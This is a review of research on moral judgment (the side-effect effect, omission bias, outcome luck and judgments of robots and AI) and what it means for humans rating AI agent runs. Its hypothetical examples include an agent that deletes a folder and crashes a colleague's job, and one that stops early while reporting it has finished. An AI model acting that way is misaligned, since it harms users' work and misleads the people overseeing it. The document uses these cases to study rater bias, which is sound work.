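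Scoring the agent lower for crashing the job than for rescuing it is not in itself a bias, because a foreseen effect bears on how good the decision was. But raters need a reason to take away 20 points for the harm and add only 3 for the benefit. If they are judging the agent's character, they have one, since an agent that doesn't care about a benefit earns little credit for producing it. If they are judging the decision, a known benefit should arguably count for as much as an equal known harm, whatever the agent's attitude. Knobe's experiments had no neutral version, so they can't show how far either rating lay from a neutral one.

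### Intention as a partly moral idea

Researchers agree much more about the size of the asymmetry in judgments of intention than about its cause. Knobe and Dean Pettit argue that moral judgment is part of how people understand intention. In their account, people place the agent's attitude toward an effect on a scale from strongly against to strongly in favor, and compare it with the attitude they would expect a person to have. If the agent is more in favor than expected, they call the effect intentional.

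Made-up numbers can illustrate the comparison. The chairman doesn't care either way, so his attitude is 0 in both versions. People expect anyone to be somewhat against harming the environment, say −3, and somewhat in favor of helping it, say +3. At 0, the chairman is more favorable towards the harm than people expect, so they call it intentional. He is also less favorable towards the help than they expect, so they call that unintentional.

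In *What is the cognitive basis of the side-effect effect?*, Proft, Dieball and Rakoczy (2019) tested this account against three others. They invented a planet, Zeik, where a character called Snoj fertilizes his tree and doesn't care what the fertilizer does to the flowers nearby. In their first study, 320 people each read one version of the story and rated how much they agreed that Snoj had brought about the side effect intentionally, on a scale from 1 to 7, with 4 meaning "unsure".

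| What the side effect breaks or respects | Average if it breaks it | Average if it respects it |
|---|---|---|
| A moral norm (a neighbor's flowers die, or more of them grow) | 4.88 | 3.45 |
| A rule (gardens may contain only yellow flowers) | 4.23 | 3.23 |
| A custom (everyone grows only yellow flowers) | 4.60 | 3.50 |
| A natural regularity (all flowers on Zeik are yellow) | 3.15 | 3.45 |

The effect appeared for the moral norm, the rule and the custom, but not for the natural regularity. The statistical evidence that it depends on the kind of norm was borderline (p = 0.054), and the average ratings were fairly close to "unsure", perhaps because the setting was so strange. In four further studies, Proft and colleagues compared these results with people's answers to other questions about the same cases, including how much Snoj was to blame and what attitude people would normally have. The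 expected attitude matched the pattern best. In a sixth study, they changed the expected attitude, and judgments of intention shifted as the account predicts.

The account also covers a case that isn't about morality. In a story by Knobe and Gabriel Mendlow, a company president increases sales in Massachusetts although she knows that sales in New Jersey will fall. When Mark Phelan and Hagop Sarkissian gave people a version of this story, most said she lowered the New Jersey sales intentionally, though most did not think lowering them was bad. People presumably expect a company president to be against losing sales anywhere.

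If Pettit and Knobe are right, a rater who says that the agent intentionally crashed the colleague's job but did not intentionally rescue it is using the word "intentionally" correctly. The developer is mistaken to read the answer as a report of what the agent was aiming at. Their account predicts the same pattern for software only if people expect software to have attitudes of this kind, which experiments with robots can test.

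### What breaking a norm reveals

Richard Holton offers another explanation, based on norms in general. He argues that people break a norm intentionally whenever they break it knowingly, but follow one intentionally only if it guides what they do. The chairman knowingly breaks a norm when he harms the environment. When he helps the environment, he happens to comply with the norm, but he would have acted the same way without it.

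Kevin Uttich and Tania Lombrozo see the effect as a reasonable inference about motives. If every garden on a street has yellow flowers, a gardener who plants yellow flowers reveals little about their tastes, but one who plants blue flowers probably wanted blue. Similarly, someone who breaks a norm must have had a reason strong enough to outweigh it.

The story about the Nazi law fits both explanations, since the company head violates the law, which is the most obvious norm in the story even though it is evil. The second of the 2021 experiments also fits both. In it, 52 students rated helping bad recipients, such as imprisoned murderers, as more intentional than helping good ones. The results from Zeik are a problem for Uttich and Lombrozo, who expected the effect for merely unusual events too. A blue flower on a planet of yellow ones should have been revealing, but it made no difference unless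 people followed a rule or custom.

There is separate evidence that people infer what the chairman wanted. In *Can Unintended Side Effects be Intentional?*, Guglielmo and Malle (2010) argue that people judge intention by the agent's desire in moral and nonmoral cases alike. According to McGuire's summary, they think people hear "I don't care" as a sign of moderate desire when the effect is bad, and of almost no desire when it is good. Only 40% to 59% of participants called the harm intentional when the chairman regretted it, and 56% called the help intentional when he welcomed it. Pettit and Knobe reply that the difference in perceived desire itself needs explaining, and that the same comparison with an expected attitude could produce it.

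Whether a rater is making a mistake depends on which view is right. If Holton is right, the rater is correct, because knowingly breaking a norm is enough to count as breaking it intentionally. If Uttich and Lombrozo are right, the rater is drawing a sound conclusion from limited evidence, much as Hedden's juror does after learning of a derailment. That defense is weaker when the rater has good evidence about motives. If an agent's notes give its reason for deleting the folder and the rater trusts them, the rater learns nothing more about what the agent wanted from the crashed job.

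### Blame first, intention second

Knobe originally suggested that the asymmetry in blame and praise might cause the asymmetry in judgments of intention. Ratings of blame and praise in the first two experiments correlated with the answers about intention (r = 0.53), but a correlation can't show which judgment came first. According to the culpable control model, which Nobes and colleagues discussed in connection with negligence, blame comes first, and people call the harm intentional to justify blaming the chairman.

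In an article for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, Clark also attributes the effect to a strong motive to blame. Clark reports that people in cultures that put more weight on interdependence are more likely than Americans to see helpful side effects as intended, because they find them more praiseworthy. Apparently, both praise and blame can affect judgments of intention.

Other results suggest that blame does not fully explain judgments of intention. People blamed the company head in Nazi Germany about equally in both versions, but their judgments of whether he acted intentionally differed greatly. In the first 2021 experiment, students thought that bad characters caused harm more intentionally than good characters did, but did not blame them significantly more. Blame also matched the results from Zeik less well than expected attitudes did. *Can the Knobe Effect Be Explained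 Away?* (Cova, Lantian and Boudesseul, 2016) reports new evidence that moral evaluations can shape judgments of intention, so factors such as the agent's desires and beliefs may not fully explain those judgments either.

If this explanation is right, the rater is plainly mistaken, because blame should depend partly on what the agent intended, and the rater has instead inferred the intention from the blame. A developer who treated a low score and a tick beside "intentional" as separate pieces of evidence would also be misled, since both came from the same reaction.

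### The answers on offer

Fred Adams and Annie Steadman think the yes-or-no question accounts for much of the result. Saying that the chairman did not intentionally harm the environment can sound like excusing him, so people say he harmed it intentionally, whatever they believe about his intentions. Adams and Steadman accept that people talk this way, as Knobe notes in a reply, but doubt that it reveals what people mean by "intentional".

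The strongest support for this view comes from Guglielmo and Malle, who let participants choose among several descriptions, including one on which the chairman acted knowingly. Participants rarely picked the one that called the harm intentional. People may also interpret the questions about helping and harming differently. In *Understanding Side-Effect Intentionality Asymmetries* (2020), Laurent, Reich and Skorinko report that participants took the question about helping literally, but not the question about harming. If people understand "intentionally harmed" as "went ahead knowing that harm would follow", they are right to answer yes.

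The narrower claim, that people say "intentional" only because they want to express blame, has less support. In the German survey, everyone rated how much blame or praise the chairman deserved before answering the question about intention. Those who read about the harm could therefore condemn him first, and 90.5% still called the harm intentional. However, Matthew Lindauer and Nicholas Southwood seemed to remove the effect with a longer statement, which people tended to agree with. It said that the chairman didn't intentionally harm the environment but did so knowingly, was morally responsible and should be blamed.

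Three later experiments suggest that this agreement meant less than it seemed to. In the first, 67 people ranked four statements, and most placed one that affirmed both intention and responsibility above one that denied intention but affirmed responsibility. In the second, half of the people who rated all four statements agreed with both of these statements, which contradict each other about intention. In the third, 54 people first rated whether the chairman was responsible and to blame, and on average they still agreed afterwards that he had harmed the environment intentionally.

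Someone who agrees with both statements may be using "intentional" in two senses. Nichols and Ulatowski found the same split in participants' explanations, some of which cited what the chairman knew and others what he wanted. If this ambiguity is the main cause, the problem is with the rating form, since a rater who ticks "intentional" for the crashed job may mean only that the agent predicted the crash.

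The explanations are compatible, and more than one may be needed. Proft and colleagues give the best direct comparison. Their results favor the explanation based on expected attitudes, but they tested it against only three rivals. Schmidt-Petri and colleagues conclude from the variation in their sample that almost certainly no single explanation fits everyone.

### Judging real decisions

All of these experiments used stories. Feltz, Harris and Perez instead had 45 people play a game for real money. Each player had ten tokens and could keep them for 10 points each or put them into a group account for 12 points each. Each token in the account took 3 points from every other player in one condition and gave every other player 3 points in the other. Players then judged their own choice and a choice attributed to another player.

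The researchers found no reliable difference in how intentional people considered the other player's harmful and helpful side effects. When people judged themselves, they rated the harm as less intentional than the help (2.3 versus 3.1 on a scale from 1 to 7). McGuire reports that Wellen and Danks also found no difference when observers judged real actions, and concludes that the effect may be an artifact of made-up cases.

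The game's results don't support a conclusion that strong. The comparison of players' own choices included only 16 people who had caused harm and 10 who had helped, because the researchers left out anyone who had intended the effect. With groups that small, the study could easily miss a moderate difference between judgments of other players. The harm was also only a few points in a game, and nobody said they didn't care about it. Like the observers in the game, a rater who reviews an agent run judges a real action. But the agent may also have stated in the log that it foresaw the harm and considered it irrelevant, as the chairman does in the story.

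## Experiments on acts and omissions

In the stories about side effects, the agent always caused harm by doing something. The chairman started a program, and Snoj fertilized a tree. An agent can also let harm happen by doing nothing, as when it reads that a clean-up rule will delete a folder at midnight and doesn't warn the user. Spranca, Minsk and Baron (1991), in *Omission and commission in judgment and choice*, tested whether people excuse someone for letting harm happen even when that person wanted the harm and could easily have prevented it.

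In the first story, John West, the best player at a tennis club, reaches the final of a tournament that pays $20,000 to the winner and $10,000 to the runner-up. His opponent is Ivan Lendl, a famous professional. At dinner the night before, John remembers that Ivan is allergic to cayenne pepper and that the house salad dressing contains it. John thinks a stomach ache would keep Ivan awake and give John a chance to win. In one ending, John recommends the house dressing before Ivan has chosen. In another, Ivan orders Italian dressing and John talks him into switching. In a third, Ivan orders the house dressing himself and John says nothing, although he realizes that a warning would change Ivan's mind. In all three, Ivan gets a stomach ache and John wins. In three more endings, John behaves in the same three ways, but Ivan wins anyway.

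Spranca and colleagues had 57 students read all six endings side by side, rate John's morality from 0 (not immoral at all) to −100, and write down their reasons. Thirty-seven students (65%) rated John's silence as less bad than either recommendation, and only one rated it as worse. In a second story, a witness to a car accident protects the driver at fault, either by lying to the police or by staying silent. Thirty-nine students (68%) rated silence as less bad, and none rated it as worse. Among students who distinguished the two, the gap averaged about 28 points. Some of those who did not distinguish them pointed out that the intention was the same.

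Outcomes mattered much less to these students. Only nine, in at least one of the stories, rated the behavior as worse when the plan succeeded, and all nine also judged acts more harshly than omissions in that story. By Kneer and Skoczeń's test of direct comparison, then, people are more willing to endorse the distinction between acts and omissions than the effect of luck.

### Equal intentions and stated risks

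The students might have assumed that John wanted the harm less when he kept quiet. Spranca and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment in which John is about to recommend the house dressing when Ivan orders it himself. Of 36 participants, 33 said John's intention was the same whether he spoke or not. Ten of those 33 still thought speaking was more immoral, and none thought silence was. That is a smaller share than in the first experiment, but the second experiment also left out the outcome and asked the question differently.

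In another experiment, participants rated the quality of a decision instead of its morality. They imagined treating a patient whose infection had a 20% chance of causing permanent brain damage. A procedure would stop the infection but had a 15% chance of causing the same damage. In matching cases, the two risks were swapped. Most people preferred the lower risk, but across all cases participants rated doing nothing 16 points higher than treating, on a scale from −100 to 100. In 13% of comparisons they preferred doing nothing although it was riskier, and in only 2% they preferred the procedure although it was riskier. They knew the odds and were judging their own options, so they didn't have to guess at anyone's hidden motives.

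### The size of the effect

In *Action-inaction asymmetries in moral scenarios*, Jamison, Yay and Feldman (2020) repeated the tennis and accident stories in a preregistered experiment (they published their plan before collecting data). They recruited 313 Americans through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Each person read one ending of each story and had to answer five comprehension questions correctly before rating anything. The table gives the difference between ratings of acts and omissions as Cohen's d, which is positive where the rating was higher for acts.

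| Judgment | Tennis story | Accident story |
|---|---|---|
| How immoral the behavior was | 0.45 | 0.47 |
| How much compensation the victim should get | 0.53 | 0.40 |
| Whether the person understood the effect | 0.27 | 0.21 |
| Whether the person intended the effect | 0.28 | 0.58 |

Jamison and colleagues treat compensation as a measure of responsibility, so it is the study's closest measure to a rating of blame. They call the third row "causality", but the question was about what John or the witness understood, so it is weak evidence about who caused the harm. The 95% interval for that row also includes zero in the accident story.

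They put the original effects on immorality at 1.21 and 1.46, about three times as large. These figures are rough, because the 1991 article didn't report the averages needed to calculate them, and the students had seen all the endings together. The 2020 figures are the better guide for ratings of single runs.

The effect extends beyond these two stories. *Omissions and Byproducts across Moral Domains* (DeScioli, Asao and Kurzban, 2012) compared acts with omissions for twelve kinds of offense, including physical injury, cheating and littering. Participants rated omissions as less wrong than acts for eleven of them, and the difference for the twelfth, marijuana use, was borderline.

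Yeung, Yay and Feldman (2022), in *Action and Inaction in Moral Judgments and Decisions*, combined 49 effects from 21 samples and found an average omission effect of g = 0.45 (95% confidence interval 0.14 to 0.77). (Hedges' g is Cohen's d corrected for small samples.) The effect was stronger for judgments of morality and blame than for people's own decisions. Tests for publication bias, the tendency of journals to print positive results, were mixed, but the effect survived most of the corrections. *Is there an omission effect in prosocial behavior?*, a laboratory experiment on generosity, found no omission effect in participants' choices but suggests that one might still appear in judgments of other people.

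If ratings have a standard deviation of 20 points, as in the earlier example of the deleted folder, the average effect is 9 points and the interval runs from about 3 to 15. But the interval describes the average over many tasks, and a single task could fall well outside it. A rough 95% range for a new task is

$$0.45 \pm 1.96\sqrt{0.16^2 + \tau^2},$$

where 0.16 is the standard error implied by the published interval and $\tau$ is the standard deviation of the true effect from task to task. If $\tau$ were 0.5, a made-up figure, the range would run from about −0.6 to 1.5. A developer could then expect anything from a strong bias against acts to a moderate bias against omissions.

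Effects seem to vary a great deal between studies. An earlier version of the analysis, *Omission-Commission Asymmetries in Morality*, attributed 94% of the variation between results to real differences rather than chance, and noted that some studies had found almost no effect or the opposite one. It also put the average effect at 0.80, so the average changed considerably between versions. The published version found signs that the effect depends on the study's design, the type of outcome and whether the person had a responsible role, but 21 samples are too few to settle these questions.

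### Why acts seem worse

One explanation is that people see acts as causes of harm and omissions as background. Cushman and Young argue that many patterns in moral judgment come from ordinary, nonmoral judgments about cause and intention. The reasons students gave for their ratings of John fit this view. Of the 26 who judged his silence more leniently and gave clear answers about causation, 22 said he played a larger causal role when he spoke, and that this justified the difference. In later experiments, Spranca and colleagues found that people were more lenient when the harm would also have happened if the person had been absent. They consider this a mistake, since the person was present and could have prevented the harm.

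In the replication, talking Ivan out of the Italian dressing raised ratings of immorality by d = 0.60 compared with silence, while recommending the house dressing before he had chosen raised them by d = 0.30. The first effect may be larger because it is much clearer that John's words made Ivan ill when Ivan had already ordered something else.

A second explanation is that acts seem more intentional than omissions, as they did to Jamison and colleagues' participants. This can't be the full explanation, because ten people in the second 1991 experiment condemned speaking more than silence after saying that the intention was the same.

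According to a third explanation, acts usually break clearer rules than omissions do. The rule against lying to the police, for example, is clearer than the duty to come forward as a witness. Willemsen and Reuter (2016), in *Is there really an omission effect?*, argue that earlier studies compared violations of unequal rules. When they matched the rules, the omission effect disappeared, even if the person foresaw and intended the harm.

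In 2021, researchers compared the causal and norm explanations in a game played for real money. In the first experiment, 210 people played in groups of five. A player could press a red button to gain 40 units, which cost another player 120. Someone else could undo the loss by pressing a green button, at a cost of 40. If nobody did, a bystander could propose fines for those who had pressed red, those who had not pressed green, or both. The researchers varied how many people had each button. The average proposed fine was higher for pressing red than for not pressing green in 32 of 37 groups in one version and 27 of 35 in the other.

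Afterwards, 51% of participants said it was fairer to punish the action, 30% said the two were equally fair, and 19% said it was fairer to punish the omission. The difference in fines came mostly from the first group. A statistical model predicted that people who most strongly favored punishing the action would spend 2.6 units more on punishing an action than an omission, compared with 0.6 units more for people who considered both equally fair. This supports the norm explanation, although people may have adjusted their views on fairness to match the fines they had already proposed.

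A second experiment, with 138 people, also asked how much they agreed, on a scale from 1 to 7, that each behavior was a cause of the loss. Agreement averaged 5.3 for pressing red and 4.4 for not pressing green. The size of this difference did not reliably predict whom people punished, but neither did views on fairness this time, and 23 groups were too few to detect a modest link. The two behaviors also differ in more than action and inaction, since the player who pressed red created the loss, while the player who did not press green declined to pay to repair it.

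DeScioli, Bruening and Kurzban (2011) propose a fourth explanation in *The omission effect in moral cognition*. Accusing someone is risky unless others agree, and omissions leave little evidence to persuade them with. People may therefore have learned to judge omissions leniently, and wrongdoers may have learned to prefer them. In an experiment in *The omission strategy* (DeScioli, Christner and Kurzban), players could take another player's money either by acting or by failing to act. They chose the omission more often when a third person could punish them.

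### When the difference is justified

Spranca and colleagues accept that people usually have good reason to treat omissions more leniently. Someone who fails to help may not have known that help was needed, whereas people who act usually know what they are doing. Acting also tends to take more effort, which suggests a stronger intention. But they consider it a mistake to treat omissions more leniently when knowledge and intention are known to be equal.

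Raters often don't know an AI agent's intentions. Suppose the agent opens a long page of documentation that mentions the midnight clean-up, but never refers to the clean-up afterwards. It may have overlooked the rule, misjudged its importance, or noticed it and not cared. A deletion command makes the agent's intention clearer. Spranca and colleagues also allow that a harmful act may be better evidence of bad character than a harmful omission, so a rater trying to predict what an agent will do next could reasonably score the deletion and the omission differently.

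How people judge an omission also depends on the person's duties. One student wrote that it wasn't John's responsibility to warn Ivan, and a tennis opponent arguably has less of a duty to do so than a doctor or a friend. Jonathan Haidt and Jonathan Baron found that people distinguish less between acts and omissions when someone has a responsible role. An AI agent with access to a user's files is more like an employee than an opponent, so leniency toward its omissions is harder to defend. However, people may not judge a machine's inaction as they would a person's.

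Philosophers disagree about other cases. Jonathan Bennett argued that the difference between acting and not acting consists of morally unimportant features, such as how many ways there are to produce the result. Frances Kamm and others think the difference matters in itself. Spranca and colleagues side with Bennett because they believe the opposing arguments rest on intuitions that may be biased. But they concede that people might judge better overall by always respecting the distinction than by trying to work out when to ignore it.

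In ratings of ex ante quality, skipping a warning is as bad as skipping a backup check if the two take the same effort and skipping either carries the same risk of losing the same files.

### Omissions in an agent run

These experiments used stories and games about people, so we can only infer how they apply to agent runs. In any run, there are countless things the agent could have done but didn't, and most are irrelevant. *Cause by Omission and Norm* (Henne, Pinillos and De Brigard, 2016) calls the difficulty of picking out the relevant ones the selection problem. Expectations help to solve it. According to *Omissions and expectation* (Willemsen, 2018), speakers of languages such as German and Polish call it an omission when a friend doesn't come, but not when anyone else doesn't. For an agent, the expectation might come from the user's instructions, the developer's rules or ordinary good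 practice.

| Omission | Example | What the log contains |
|---|---|---|
| Not warning | The agent reads about the clean-up rule and doesn't tell the user | The rule, but no message about it |
| Not checking | The agent deletes a folder without looking for a backup | The deletion, but no check before it |
| Stopping early | The agent frees half the space requested and ends the run | A final message and an unfinished task |
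| Declining a task | The agent refuses to delete anything and the disk fills up | A refusal, perhaps with reasons |

Only the missing warning closely resembles John's silence. A missing check usually comes before an act, such as a deletion, so raters may judge the two together as one reckless act and show no leniency. An agent that stops early and reports that it has finished makes a false statement, which is an act. A refusal is an omission that the agent announces, and it may be the right choice if the request was dangerous.

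To decide whether an omission caused harm, a rater has to imagine what would have happened if the agent had acted. Stephan, Willemsen and Gerstenberg (2017) found in *Marbles in inaction* that people treat an omission as a cause to the extent that acting would have changed the outcome. Suppose an agent doesn't warn a user at 11 p.m. that a folder is about to be lost. If the user was asleep until morning, a warning would not have saved the folder, but staying silent was still a poor decision if the agent had no way of knowing the user was asleep.

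Raters may also fail to notice an omission. The tennis story includes the fact that John says nothing, but an agent's log has no entry for a warning it didn't send. The rater has to spot the rule, remember it through dozens of later steps and realize that no message followed. If a folder is lost, the rater may look back for the cause, but nothing prompts them to do so if the user happens to have a copy. Some forms also make omissions harder to record. For example, the side-effects question in *AgentRewardBench* is about unnecessary actions, so it doesn't cover a missing warning.

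Some made-up numbers show how the two problems combine. Suppose that raters take off 20 points for a harmful deletion and 11 for an equally harmful failure to warn, a difference of 9 points that matches the average effect in the meta-analysis. If only 40% of raters notice the missing warning, the average penalty for it is

$$0.4 \times 11 = 4.4 \text{ points}.$$

The gap between the two runs grows from 9 points to 15.6, and the increase comes entirely from raters who never saw the omission. Using language models as judges may not close the gap, since researchers have found omission bias in them too, according to an abstract reprinted by National Affairs.

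## Experiments in which the agent is a robot or an AI

Psychologists test whether people judge machines as they judge each other by replacing the person in a story with a robot or an AI and changing as little else as possible. They have done this for all three effects. People usually distinguish less between acts and omissions when the agent is a machine. The outcome effect and the side-effect effect have each reversed in at least one set of experiments, but few researchers have tried to replicate those reversals.

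### Less blame after harm

Stuart and Kneer (2021), in *Guilty Artificial Minds*, wrote a story in which Jarvis manages a company's potato fields and uses a new fertilizer that pollutes the groundwater. Depending on the version, Jarvis is an employee, a subcontracting firm or a robot with artificial intelligence that can make its own decisions. The versions also vary whether Jarvis knows about the pollution and whether it harms anyone. Many people suffer serious health problems when a dry season keeps the fertilizer concentrated, but nobody does when rain dilutes it. Each of 513 people in the United States read one of the twelve versions and rated how wrong the action was and how much blame Jarvis deserved, from 1 to 7.

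What Jarvis knew affected blame the most, whatever kind of agent Jarvis was. After setting aside variation due to the other factors, Jarvis's knowledge accounted for 22% of the variation in blame, and the kind of agent accounted for 4%. Whether people fell ill affected blame differently for the employee and the robot. When the employee didn't know about the pollution, participants blamed him more if people fell ill, which is the usual outcome effect. They blamed the robot less if people fell ill, which Stuart and Kneer call the inverse outcome effect.

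The evidence that the weather affected the agents differently is strong (p < 0.001). The evidence that harm lowered the robot's blame is weaker, with p = 0.047 when the robot knew about the pollution and p = 0.078 when it didn't. Because different people judged the two cases, the results can be combined, giving p ≈ 0.008. But Stuart and Kneer had not predicted the effect, each version had only about 43 readers, and there seems to be no published replication. The safer conclusion is that harm did not raise the robot's blame the way it raised the employee's.

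Stuart and Kneer suggest three explanations, none of which they tested. They favor the idea that people want to avoid a responsibility gap, where harm occurs and nobody can properly take the blame. On this account, participants hold back from blaming the robot when people fall ill because they are looking for a human who is really responsible, but have no reason to hold back when nobody falls ill. People may also use blame to teach. They blame the robot after a near miss so that it will behave better, but after real harm they would rather teach the person behind it. Finally, people may use blame to make an example of someone, which works better with humans than with robots. Stuart and Kneer point out that this last idea doesn't explain why participants blamed the robot so much when no harm occurred.

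The story stated that Jarvis knew about the pollution, but when people fell ill, participants agreed with this less for the robot than for the employee (p = 0.027). When nobody fell ill, they agreed equally for both. They were as willing to say that the robot "was aware" or "knew" as that it "had information", so they were not treating its knowledge as a figure of speech. Participants may therefore have blamed the robot less because they doubted that it knew, although they might also have expressed those doubts to excuse it.

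An average can hide two groups of people who respond in opposite ways. Komatsu, Malle and Scheutz (2021), in *Blaming the Reluctant Robot*, report that about a third of participants in earlier American studies refused to treat a robot as a proper target of blame, for instance because it only follows its programs. If a share $q$ of participants refuse and choose 1, the lowest rating, while the others give an average of $b$, the overall average is

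$$\bar{B} = (1-q)\,b + q.$$

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that 10% of participants refuse to blame the robot when nobody is hurt, and 35% refuse when people fall ill, because the illness makes them look for a human to blame. Participants who refuse give the robot a blame rating of 1. Everyone else shows the ordinary outcome effect, and their rating rises from 5 to 5.5. The average across all participants still falls, from 4.6 to 3.9. Stuart and Kneer excluded people who failed an attention check or answered too quickly, but not people who refused to blame a robot, so their data may contain such a mixture. Raters whose job is to score an agent can't easily refuse, so their scores may follow the ordinary pattern even if the inverse effect is real.

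### Harm, intention and perceived agency

The book *How Humans Judge Machines* (Hidalgo et al., 2021) seems to report the opposite. Based on more than 80 randomized experiments, it concludes that people judge machines mainly by outcomes and humans more by intentions. If so, outcomes should matter more for the robot than for the employee.

Zhang, Conway and Hidalgo (2022), in *Why people judge humans differently from machines*, tested the conclusion again with 625 people in the United Kingdom. Participants read about Alice, who was either a human or one of four machines, and judged her actions in nine situations. In one, she operates an excavator and digs through a grave without noticing it. In another, she swerves to avoid a falling tree and seriously injures a pedestrian. Participants rated how wrong, how harmful and how intentional each action was. Zhang and colleagues then predicted wrongness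 ($W$) from perceived harm ($H$) and perceived intention ($I$), all on scales from 0 to 1:

$$W = B_0 + B_1H + B_2I + B_3HI.$$

In this model, the weight that people give to harm is $B_1 + B_3I$. This was $0.204 + 0.226I$ for the human and $0.334 + 0.158I$ for the machines. At the median rating of intention, $I = 0.2$, the weight was about 0.25 for the human and 0.37 for the machines. Moving from no harm to the greatest harm therefore raised wrongness by about a quarter of the scale for a human and by more than a third for a machine. At the median rating of harm, intention had a larger weight for the human (about 0.46) than for the machines (about 0.28).

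The text described the four machines as differing in agency (the ability to plan and act) and in how much they could feel. When it described a machine as high in agency, the weight on harm fell from 0.38 to about 0.28, close to the figure for a human. A capacity for feeling made no consistent difference. Zhang and colleagues also conclude that agency increases the weight on intention, but that result depends on dropping a term that was significant in only one of their two models. When the term is included, the weight on intention at a typical level of harm hardly changes in one model and falls in the other.

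These results are compatible with the inverse outcome effect, because they concern a different kind of outcome. Zhang and colleagues compared different events, some more harmful than others, and none of their stories had a second version in which Alice was lucky. Their weights show that people who see more harm in a machine's action also think it more wrong. Stuart and Kneer kept the action the same and changed only the weather. A rater could consider losing months of work much worse than losing a day's work, especially when a machine is at fault, and still give the same rating whether or not a backup happened to exist.

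### Side effects caused by robots

If the side-effect effect depends on expected attitudes, as Pettit and Knobe argue, it may be weaker for machines that seem less human. *You Did That on Purpose!* (Kegel and Ghanem, 2024) compares judgments of a human, a humanoid robot (roughly human in shape) and an android (closely resembling a person). It finds the effect for the human and the android but not for the humanoid robot, and concludes that the effect becomes more relevant as robots become more human-like.

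This fits the idea that people expect human attitudes from things that look human. But finding a significant effect for one robot and not for another doesn't prove that people judge the two differently, since the second effect may have been only slightly smaller. Kegel and Ghanem also tested existing explanations of the effect, and these failed to account for the result with the android. It is hard to say whether people would judge a software agent more like the android or more like the other robot, because it has no face or body but its notes can read like a human colleague's.

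How an agent is described may matter more than how it looks. In *The impact of action descriptions on attribution of moral responsibility towards robots*, O'Reilly, Marchesi and Wykowska (2025) ran seven experiments with stories about a human or a robot. Some stories contained mentalistic descriptions, meaning descriptions of what the agent thinks or wants. With these descriptions, participants rated the human's action as more intentional, and the human as more responsible, when the consequence was bad than when it was good. They also held the robot more responsible for bad consequences than for good ones, but did not think it had acted more intentionally. Participants' ratings of the robot therefore showed McGuire's asymmetry in blame and praise but not the one in intention.

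O'Reilly and colleagues then removed the mentalistic descriptions and made the question about responsibility clearer. This reversed the asymmetry. Participants now gave both the human and the robot higher ratings of intention, and more praise, when the consequence was good. The researchers suggest that people prefer a charitable explanation when a story doesn't mention a guilty state of mind. The experiments don't show how much each change contributed, though a clearer question about responsibility seems unlikely to alter answers about intention.

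The difference could matter for agent runs because raters don't all see the same record. Reading the agent's notes about the colleague's overnight job is similar to reading the chairman's announcement that he doesn't care, while seeing only the commands and the final state of the disk is closer to reading the reduced stories. If the pattern carries over, raters who read the notes would take off more points for the crash than they would add for the rescue, and raters who see only the commands and the disk might do the opposite. Nobody has tested this with real logs, and raters may also infer from the commands what the agent was thinking.

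### Robots that do nothing

Most experiments on machines and omissions use a version of the trolley problem, a philosophers' puzzle about whether to kill one person to save several. *Sacrifice One For the Good of Many?* (Malle, Scheutz and colleagues, 2015) uses a version in which a repairman or a repair robot in a coal mine sees a train carrying four miners toward a wall. Switching the train to a side track would save the four but kill another miner working there. The harms are unequal, unlike those in the story of John West, so the difference in blame between switching the train and leaving it alone mixes omission bias with people's views about sacrificing one person for several. But researchers can still compare how people judge the human and the robot, because both face the same choice.

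In two experiments with 316 people, participants expected the robot, more than the human, to sacrifice the one miner. They blamed the human more for switching the train than for doing nothing, and blamed the robot more than the human for doing nothing.

*Which Robot Am I Thinking About?* (Malle, Scheutz and colleagues, 2016) added pictures. Two groups read the same text, but one saw a mechanical-looking robot and the other a humanoid one. A third group read about an "AI" that noticed the train through surveillance cameras, and a fourth read about a human. Komatsu and colleagues later ran the experiment in Japan, and then ran a new version, in which the agent opens a chute to stop the train, in Japan and the United States.

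The table shows average blame for acting minus average blame for not acting, calculated from the published averages. A negative number means that participants blamed not acting more. They answered on a slider from no blame to the most blame possible.

| Experiment | Human | Robot |
|---|---|---|
| US 2016, first experiment, mechanical-looking robot | 20.1 | −7.4 |
| US 2016, first experiment, humanoid robot | 20.1 | 10.3 |
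| US 2016, second experiment, mechanical-looking robot | 18.1 | 13.4 |
| US 2016, third experiment, robot with no picture | 30.7 | 0 |
| US 2016, third experiment, mechanical-looking robot | 17.7 | −5.1 |
| Japan 2021, switching the train | 16.3 | 5.9 |
| Japan and US 2021, opening a chute | 26.9 | 18.7 |

The robot's figure is lower than the human's in every row, but it is below zero in only two. People usually still blame a robot at least as much for acting as for not acting. Individual results are noisy. In the first experiment of 2016, the difference between the human and the robot disappeared when participants read about directing the train "toward the single miner". In the second, which had 941 participants, the difference was not significant. Komatsu and colleagues cite an average effect of d = 0.25 across studies with more than 3,000 American participants, so the typical difference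 between humans and robots is small.

The studies differ on whether the change comes from blame for acting or blame for not acting. In the first experiment of 2016, participants blamed the mechanical-looking robot far less than the human for acting (24.0 against 47.9) and only slightly more for not acting (31.4 against 27.8). In the 2021 experiment with the chute, they blamed the robot and the human about equally for acting, but blamed the robot more for not acting (23.7 against 14.3). Participants who refuse to blame robots may explain part of this difference. Komatsu and colleagues excluded them from the analysis, while the 2016 averages include their low ratings, which reduce the robot's blame for both choices.

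Komatsu and colleagues suggest that people can easily put themselves in a human's place and excuse a failure to act, but find this harder with a robot. The difference in blame was largest among participants who had said opening the chute was permissible and then learned that the agent hadn't opened it. They blamed the robot almost 17 points more than the human.

Results for the mechanical-looking robot may not apply to software. In the 2016 experiments, participants judged the "AI" much as they judged the human, blaming it more for acting than for not acting. Malle and Scheutz suspect that participants had different reasons for judging the AI this way, because most people have no clear idea of what an AI is and may not know how to evaluate it. When the third experiment included pictures, 45% of participants rejected the AI as a target of blame, compared with 26% for the two robots.

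*Moral Judgments of Human vs. AI Agents in Moral Dilemmas* reports a different pattern. In the first of these 2023 experiments, 195 Chinese students judged a railway worker or an AI program that could redirect a trolley to kill one person instead of five. They blamed the AI more than the worker (44.0 against 31.6 out of 100), and whether the agent acted made no significant difference. In the second, the agent could save five people only by pushing someone off a footbridge, and another 194 students blamed pushing more than not pushing (53.2 against 38.1). The effect of acting did not depend on the kind of agent in either experiment, so the studies provide no evidence that people apply a special standard to an AI's omissions. A third experiment, in which 236 students judged both dilemmas, did not clearly replicate the extra blame for the AI.

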